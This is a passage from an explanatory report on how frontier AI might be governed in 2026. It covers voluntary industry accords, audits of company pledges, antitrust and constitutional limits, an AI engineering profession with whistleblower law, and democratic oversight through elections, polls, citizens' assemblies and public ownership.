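- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

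The dates improve on a general promise because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of the reported milestones carries a penalty or requires the auditor to publish its findings. The accord also lets the companies choose their own auditors.

Two international pledges are weaker still. The Paris call for AI safety and security commits ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Six governments have joined them. BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that nobody has explained how enforcement would work. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace before executives from several leading developers. Under one principle, developers and deployers should share "proportionate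 responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National, the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Companies have been signing voluntary AI pledges since July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights against theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

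A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and not disclosed how, sometimes for sensible reasons. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, gave 13 developers an average of about 41 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the criteria and the list of companies, so the fall does not reflect only changes in the companies' behaviour. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, because both faced the same questions and IBM evidently could answer them.

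The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published the same month, graded eight developers. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, but a panel of outside experts did the grading. None of these assessments covers the accord's new controls, which could work better because they have deadlines. The assessments suggest that a voluntary system produces a few conscientious companies and many less careful ones.

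### Weak enforcement

TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that international financial standards succeeded because countries and banks faced consequences for ignoring them. If compliance is voluntary, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Hassabis answers that the voluntary stage is temporary. Nobody has settled methods for testing frontier models yet, and a law that made today's tests compulsory might lock in bad ones. A voluntary trial would let testers find the tests' faults first. This is a good reason to start with voluntary testing, but the plan depends on a government eventually making the tests compulsory, which the White House has so far declined to do.

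A private body could also make it more expensive for members to leave. In the example of the five developers, a developer gains $3 billion a year by cheating, so the threat of expulsion deters cheating only if a member expects expulsion to cost it more than that. It might cost that much if insurers charged non-members much more or government departments refused to buy from them. Without such outside support, a developer that finds the rules expensive can resign.

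The industry's leaders increasingly concede that self-regulation is not enough. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, similarly argues from the history of finance that a self-regulatory organisation could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing", in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026).

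### Newcomers and antitrust law

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that safety rules impose fixed costs. Tests that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. He was criticising Amodei's proposals for legislation, but the objection applies equally to an industry body that large companies design. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

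Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which answers Sacks's objection for the smallest companies. But a small model that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous. Much therefore depends on the definition of "frontier", which the Standards Authority would write itself. 李 reports that some in the industry fear the Authority will exclude open-source developers from setting the standards. Their fear has a precedent from 1980, when makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later refused to shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability.

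American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard against its effect on competition, but they treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal almost automatically. A shared method for testing models is therefore fairly safe legally, but a private agreement to delay new models is much riskier. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would require such an agreement, as would the shared limits on the intelligence of AI systems that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November, if the companies adopted them without a law.

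Government supervision can reduce this danger. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that securities law displaced antitrust law for certain conduct by investment banks, partly because the SEC actively supervised that conduct. Congress could also write an exemption for AI safety. A Standards Authority that answers to no agency could claim neither protection, so it would be most exposed to legal challenge where the industry most needs to act together.

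### Handing public power to a private body

Frazier warns that advocates of audited self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its constitutional barriers or its recurring failures. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set terms for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission approved or changed them. Private bodies may therefore help to regulate if a public agency keeps the final say.

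Courts still apply the principle to FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the American market would have similar power, so a public agency would probably need the chance to review its decisions before they took effect.

That agency would have to understand the verdict. If the SEC or CAISI merely signed what the private experts sent it, a court might doubt that it had kept the final say. If it checked the work properly, it would need many of the technical staff it lacked, which was why it relied on private experts. The SEC can also spend up to 240 days reviewing a contested FINRA rule, and a similar delay would remove much of an AI self-regulator's advantage in speed. Legislators could let the body issue emergency rules that expire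 unless the agency confirms them, but until then developers would have to follow rules that no public official had approved.

Secrecy makes the review harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies, and its findings could be national security secrets. Courts and regulators normally publish their reasons, but this body could not publish all of its own. The article proposes that funders outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. That would limit the companies' influence over the standard, but they could still refuse access to their models until a law required it.

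## The case for AI workers as an independent profession

A profession is more independent than an industry body, which answers to the companies that fund it. Members of a profession owe duties to the public that override an employer's orders, and their peers can take away their right to practise. A hospital can tell a doctor which ward to work on, but if it orders her to give a drug she knows to be dangerous, she must refuse. If she obeys, a medical board can revoke her licence, even if the hospital objects.

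Supporters of an AI profession want researchers and engineers to have the same duty. These workers see problems before anyone outside the company does. They are also hard to replace, because few people know how to train a frontier model, so they can delay a dangerous project by refusing to work on it. They will lose this leverage if AI takes over the work.

Workers who recognise a danger may be unable to prevent it if they have no right to refuse. In January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of its booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

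### What AI work lacks

AI researchers have no binding professional rules like those in medicine, law and parts of engineering. They can join the Association for Computing Machinery, which has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but an expelled member can still work for any developer. The right-hand column below shows how a real profession might operate.

| | In established professions | In a frontier developer |
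|---|---|---|
| Licence | Doctors and lawyers may not practise without one, and engineers need one to approve plans for a bridge | Only a licensed engineer could certify a training run or a release as safe |
| Enforceable code | In many American states, licensed engineers must notify an authority if an employer overrules them on a danger to the public | The engineer could not certify a model that had failed a required test, or hide the result |
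| Disciplinary body | Medical boards and courts hear complaints and can suspend or remove a licence | A board could demand test records and suspend anyone who certified a model falsely |
| Protected refusal | Some American courts let professionals sue an employer that dismisses them for obeying their code | The developer could not dismiss or demote an engineer for refusing to certify |

A licence matters only if the law requires it for some task. American states license engineers, but most exempt those who work for manufacturers, so a car designer usually needs no licence. Software engineers could take a national licensing exam from 2013, but only 81 candidates had done so when the organisers announced its end in 2018, because hardly any employer or law required the licence. For a licence to matter in AI, legislators would have to make a licensed engineer's signature a condition of training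 or releasing a frontier model.

A professional code for AI workers has to be specific if it is to protect them from dismissal. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused in the 1970s to work on trials of a children's medicine that contained saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but Pierce lost because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. An AI engineer who relied on a general promise to "benefit humanity" would probably lose for the same reason.

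Refusal is also a weak safeguard if the employer can ask somebody else. Suppose a developer needs one signature to release an unsafe model. Twenty engineers are qualified to sign, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so a manager who asks them all has about an 88 per cent chance of getting a signature. If the fear of losing a licence raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 99 per cent, the manager's chance falls to about 18 per cent.

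A better rule would send the first refusal to the disciplinary body and bar anyone else from signing until that body decides. The manager would then get only one attempt, with a 10 per cent chance of success even among the less cautious engineers, unless he knew which engineer to ask first. The drawback is that one mistaken engineer could hold up a safe model.

### What staff have done so far

AI workers have sometimes changed a company's decision without any of these protections. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

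A staff revolt at OpenAI also reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, using their power against the board responsible for overseeing the chief executive. They may have sincerely believed that the directors, who had explained very little, were wrecking the company. But many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. A code of conduct might not have changed their minds, because a duty to protect the public does not determine who should run a company.

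The next dispute was over what former staff could say. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details, although the agreements may partly explain why.

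"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, had far more support. It had 1,134 signatures from employees of leading developers at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and more than 1,200 a day later. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed, by a rough count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

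The letter made no demands of any company, and there is no evidence that it changed a company's decision. OpenAI had paused some training, but Altman attributed this to the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter and both companies endorsed it, so the letter is weak evidence that staff would defy their employers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter too mild and wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about its safety.

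Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He ended by asking other researchers whether they should use the moment to demand different conditions, according to the text in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

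Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what a race would lead to, telling Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Days after he resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the leaders of several rivals agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) presents the resignation and the essay as together putting pressure on Congress, but nobody has shown that Coxon caused the essay or changed any decision at either company. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

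Google and OpenAI gave way when staff made a specific demand that the company could meet. The 2026 letter and Coxon's posts contained no such demand.

### What whistleblower law protects

A whistleblower reports danger or wrongdoing inside their own organisation. Sayidali and colleagues explain that American federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal.

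California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Any employee of a frontier developer may report violations of that law, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Coxon trained models, so he might not have qualified even if he had written to the state's attorney general. SB 53 does not protect public posts. It requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

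The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers who report breaches of EU law. It was due to cover the AI Act from August 2026, although some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an information site. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a researcher could report a failure to do so as a breach. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. The EU's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool and promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

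Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", whether or not the company broke a law. They could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress, and no confidentiality agreement could waive that right. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then sue if it had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double their lost pay, and damages.

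The bill does not list the press or the public among those an employee may tell. It also does not protect anyone who refuses to do the work, and a profession would need that protection most. California already protects employees who refuse to break the law, but building a dangerous model is often legal.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers still trying to add provisions to the defence bill at the start of December.

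Even a strong law would not remove the financial pressure to keep quiet. Developers pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, after a set time in the job. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Other researchers who quit over safety typically waited for their shares to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested Over 'Out Of Control' AI Safety Fears*, which adds that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI.

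Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million of shares that will vest evenly over three years. If she resigns in protest, she loses all $3 million, and a law against retaliation cannot help her because nobody has retaliated. If her employer dismisses her for reporting a danger and she wins her case a year later, Grassley's bill would give her $800,000 and her job back, so she could still earn the remaining $2 million of shares. The bill does not mention shares, so a court would have to decide whether to compensate her for the $1 million that would have vested during that year.

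An AI worker dismissed after raising a safety concern would have to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and colleagues who see such a case may decide to stay silent.

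### Whose side a profession would take

Employees who own shares in a developer gain when it grows quickly, so they may not want to stop a profitable release. Kokotajlo and Coxon put money at risk anyway, but oversight cannot depend on many people doing that. US rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Legislators could apply the same rule to the engineers who certify models, who would then be paid in cash instead of shares. This would be feasible for 20 people but much harder for thousands of researchers, who could move to a country without the rule.

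Professions also tend to protect their own members. Doctors used to elect most members of the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in Britain. A public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, found that the council had been too concerned with doctors' interests. Since 2009 half of its members have come from outside medicine, and another public body can ask a court to overturn lenient disciplinary decisions. An AI board could have both safeguards from the start. It would need them more than the medical council does, since most of its expert members would have worked for the same few companies.

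Licensing could also silence outside critics. In 2017 Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström, who had a degree in electrical engineering, $500 for practising without a licence after he sent it his own calculations on the timing of traffic lights. The board later conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. An AI board with similar powers might punish independent researchers who publish a flaw in a company's model. A licence needed only to certify training runs and releases inside a developer would leave anyone free to study and criticise AI.

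The hardest objection to answer is that nobody elected these workers. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express after Coxon's resignation, argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn of danger. Some employees agree that they should not decide alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wants democratic processes to set the pace of AI progress. Legislators could at least limit or withdraw the powers of a profession created by statute, unlike those of the staff who restored Altman. But an engineer's refusal to certify a model can still harm people outside the company, such as patients waiting for a useful medical model. Legislators could let a court or regulator overrule the engineer and authorise the release, without forcing her to sign a certificate she believed to be false.

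## The case for democratic contestation

An engineer who refuses to certify a model and an official who overrules her both decide for people who chose neither of them. Supporters of democratic contestation want those people to be able to challenge such decisions and get them changed. They draw largely on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a Roman republican idea of freedom.

### The kindly master

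In Pettit's view, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. A master therefore dominates his slave even if he is kind and never gives an order. He could start interfering tomorrow, so the slave watches his moods and tries to please him. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to the companies behind advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence what people think and do without being accountable to them.

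Interference without domination is also possible. Ulysses' sailors held him to the mast on his own orders, so Pettit (2015), in *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, does not count him as unfree. A law can likewise restrain people without dominating them if they share control of its terms. Isaiah Berlin, who equated freedom with the absence of interference, thought that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects as free as a democracy would. Pettit disagrees, because the despot's subjects depend on his remaining liberal-minded.

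The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On this view, a developer that would almost certainly never harm anyone takes away very little freedom. A follower of Pettit can answer that outsiders cannot judge how likely harm is while the developer controls what they can find out.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that frontier developers dominate the people their releases affect, in Pettit's sense, because those people have no practical way to contest a release. This conclusion fits some decisions better than others. Pettit counts an act as interference only if it more or less deliberately makes someone's choices worse, and a small bank that Anthropic left off its list for Mythos lost nothing it had before. The conclusion applies more clearly to a business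 that has built its products on a model the developer can change or withdraw at will. The paper also states that developers do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. That is out of date in Europe, where the Commission has been able to demand explanations since August.

### Choosing and contesting

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares the public's two roles to those of an author and an editor. As author, the people choose representatives, who compete to propose policies, so the government is less likely to overlook a good one. As editor, individuals and groups challenge particular decisions they think serve a faction rather than the public. Elections serve the second role badly because a majority can ignore a minority's interests and insiders can hide what they are doing.

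An editor influences even the articles she doesn't change, because writers anticipate her objections and cut doubtful passages themselves. She also shares responsibility for what she lets through. Similarly, a developer that expected a public hearing might drop a reckless plan before anyone complained. But a challenge must have some chance of success before an impartial judge. The blogger who accused Anthropic of publishing its discussion of Mythos's risks too late was free to criticize the company but had nobody to appeal to.

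Pettit distinguishes this kind of control from influence. Someone who waves at cars at a busy junction will influence the traffic, probably by causing chaos. A police officer who makes the same gestures controls it, because the cars go where she directs them. Pettit argues that democracy requires control, though usually of a restrained kind. He compares the public to a cowboy who rides behind his cattle and acts only when one strays.

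Pettit also regards unelected officials, such as judges, auditors and ombudsmen, as the public's representatives if the public sets the terms on which they take office and can see whether they keep to those terms. Democratic contestation can therefore work through a regulator or a court, without a vote on every model, provided that ordinary people can bring a case and can change the rules these bodies apply.

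### Companies that govern

Pettit wrote mainly about governments. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that technology companies govern too, because their systems now determine how people find information, trade and talk to one another. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, he argues that private companies have never held so much authority over so many people. He does not want to abolish this power, but *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) requires whoever holds it to pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it.

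Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos does well on the first standard, since protecting critical software is a good aim. It does worse on procedure, because an organisation that Anthropic left out could not complain to an independent body. The company's only claim to authority was that it owned the model. A company can improve its procedures without gaining authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that companies can copy the fair procedures of public institutions but still lack the consent of the people they govern.

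The consent customers give when they sign up, which a supporter of markets could cite, doesn't cover other people the model is used to harm. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using the model never agreed to anything.

Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that the public should decide whether companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. In their view, a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life such a system would change, and human cloning shows that societies can stop a technology if they choose to. Cloning is an encouraging precedent, but it was easy to stop because few companies stood to profit from it and no government feared losing a war without it.

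### Dahl's case against the guardians

The usual objection to democratic control is that the public does not understand AI well enough. The American political scientist Robert Dahl answered a similar objection about nuclear arms in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He chose nuclear arms because they seemed to offer the best case for rule by experts, since few policies are as complicated and a mistake could kill a large part of humanity.

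In the lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) divides the case for guardians into three claims: that they know what is morally right, that they have the technical knowledge to achieve it, and that they want to do so for the public's sake. He thinks the first claim fails. A government with nuclear weapons has to decide whether it may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals have no special training in these moral questions, and Dahl suspects that their work may even dull their moral sense.

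Technical knowledge does not justify leaving these decisions to experts either. Each expert knows only part of the problem, and experts rely on scientifically untested assumptions about how the world works. When American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, many critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American air defence command's warning centre lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

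Dahl's most original point is that experts cannot settle how much risk to accept. Suppose a new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on how someone feels about gambling with lives, which is not a question of expertise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people preferred the first programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but the second when the same outcomes were described as deaths, and that sophisticated respondents were as inconsistent as everyone else.

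Dahl does not trust anyone to want to serve the public if nobody can take their power back. Citizens of a democracy can withdraw authority they have delegated, whereas subjects of true guardians could only revolt. He adds that people learn moral responsibility by taking part in government, including by making mistakes, and that guardians would deprive them of that chance.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects these arguments because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it does not answer Dahl's further point that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify and train such people, or to remove those who turn out badly.

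### From warheads to models

Suppose a hypothetical AI model would save 100,000 lives through medical research but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 50 million people. The expected loss is 50,000 lives, so someone who cares only about the average outcome would release the model. Someone who refuses to risk a catastrophe would not, and testing the model cannot settle which of them is right.

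The probability of the accident also matters. If it is really 1 in 200, the expected loss is 250,000 lives and both people would refuse. The expected outcome favours release only if the probability is below 1 in 500. Voters cannot estimate that probability, and experts disagree about it. Dahl's argument therefore supports letting the public set the level of risk it will accept while specialists try to measure whether a model meets it, but it does not show that the public should judge the measurements.

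His argument is stronger for AI in one respect. The officials who controlled nuclear weapons at least worked for an elected president, but the public never gave the executives who control frontier models any authority that it could take back.

Nuclear weapons are a discouraging comparison in another respect. Dahl wrote in 1953, in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren notes that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war, and describes how secrecy cuts citizens off from such decisions in every nuclear state. So a country that rejects guardians in principle can still have them in practice. The same could happen with AI if governments classify the most dangerous abilities of AI models.

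### The midterm elections

Americans had their first major chance to vote on AI in November 2026. Two networks of political groups, both with technology industry money, spent heavily on opposite sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) adds detail on their donors.

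| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Main backers | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its Public First Action arm | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

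The success rates are weak evidence of what money can do, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, many of them with little record on AI. The contested races are better evidence. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, although a group close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting her. Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there.

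The winning side in the Bores race also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

Campaign money therefore did not decide the election, but it may still have bought access. It also influences politicians who fear becoming the next target, an effect that a count of seats doesn't capture. Opponents of regulation have an advantage too, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats won at least 56 seats. When a developer funds candidates who favour regulation, the public still can't be sure whose version of regulation those candidates will support.

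What the voters decided is less clear. The Business Times article treats the result as a mandate for stronger oversight of AI, but it also lists living costs, the war in Iran and corruption among the reasons for the Democrats' victory. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. An election combines dozens of issues in one choice, so it is a poor way to correct a single decision about a model. This election did put people who know the subject into Congress. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the work on AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House.

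### What people tell pollsters

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would harm society more than it would help. Earlier surveys found similar caution. Half of the 5,023 American adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in June 2025 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

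Gallup's question comes closest to a policy choice, but it didn't specify a rule or what people would give up by accepting the delay. Somebody who expects AI to do harm might want a ban, a testing agency, higher taxes on developers or better schools. Kahneman and Tversky's flu experiment is another reason not to treat answers to any single wording as a precise instruction. The polls do show that unease about AI is widespread, so politicians who promise oversight are not serving just a small group of enthusiasts.

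The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* makes the more basic objection that what 50.1 per cent of people agree on for a while is rarely the will of the people. It would leave most questions to families, churches and businesses. Pettit agrees that a majority can be wrong about the common interest, so he gives minorities a right to contest decisions. But leaving AI to businesses would not give each person their own choice, because one company's release can affect everybody.

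### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to overcome ignorance by giving a few people time to learn. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens on abortion recommended ending the constitutional ban. Parliament then called a referendum in 2018, and 66 per cent of voters agreed.

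In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly without filtering them, but his government weakened or rejected many. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI over three weekends and write non-binding recommendations for European policy. These assemblies have shown that ordinary people can work through a difficult subject, but only Ireland's had a clear route to a binding decision, and its subject was much less technical than AI.

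Bogiatzis-Gibbons supports such assemblies in *Beyond Individual Accountability* and answers the complaint that their members know too little. A law can limit an assembly to a particular purpose and period, and experts can testify to it. He adds that the experts must disagree with one another, because otherwise they may capture the assembly. This is a serious difficulty for frontier AI, because many of the best-informed witnesses work, or used to work, for the companies under discussion.

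### Public input to model rules

Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, which overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The new model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities.

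OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 with over 1,000 people from several countries. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, then changed some rules and left others alone.

These exercises produced real changes, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use. Lazar and Pascal object that democratic input differs from democratic control, because whoever accepts input also decides where to allow it. Neither company asked its participants whether it should release the next model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can co-opt participation, and a company can advertise a consultation whose results it ignored. It would be harder to run a consultation just for show if an outside body chose the questions and the company had to publish its reasons for rejecting an answer.

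### Land, power and water

Local government has given residents something closer to control. AI data centres need land, electricity and water, and a town can often refuse permission to build. Forty-three American cities had voted to restrict data centres by election day, NDTV Profit reports. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion worth of projects that local resistance blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned to halt construction until the state has legal protections.

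A town can block a data centre, and residents need no technical training to read an electricity bill. But the town's power covers the building, not what happens inside it. A council would strain its legal authority by demanding a model's test results as a condition of supplying water, and the developer can usually build in another town. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarce, which would slow the whole industry, careful and careless developers alike.

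### A public share in the companies

Some politicians want the public to own part of the industry. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, has supported a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund to help workers through the transition.

Ownership could give the public both money and control, but it can easily provide one without the other. When the American government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to forgo a board seat and to vote with the directors on most matters. At Anthropic, the founders would outvote a public fund no matter how many ordinary shares it bought.

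A large stake would also give the government a reason to want early releases. In the earlier example of two developers, one gained $400 million by skipping its safety tests. A government with half the shares would be entitled to $200 million of that. Lazar and Pascal instead propose a "public option", a well-funded public research programme working alongside the private developers. This would at least give the state its own experts, though the programme would have to compete with companies that spend far more.

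### Whether ordinary people can monitor anything

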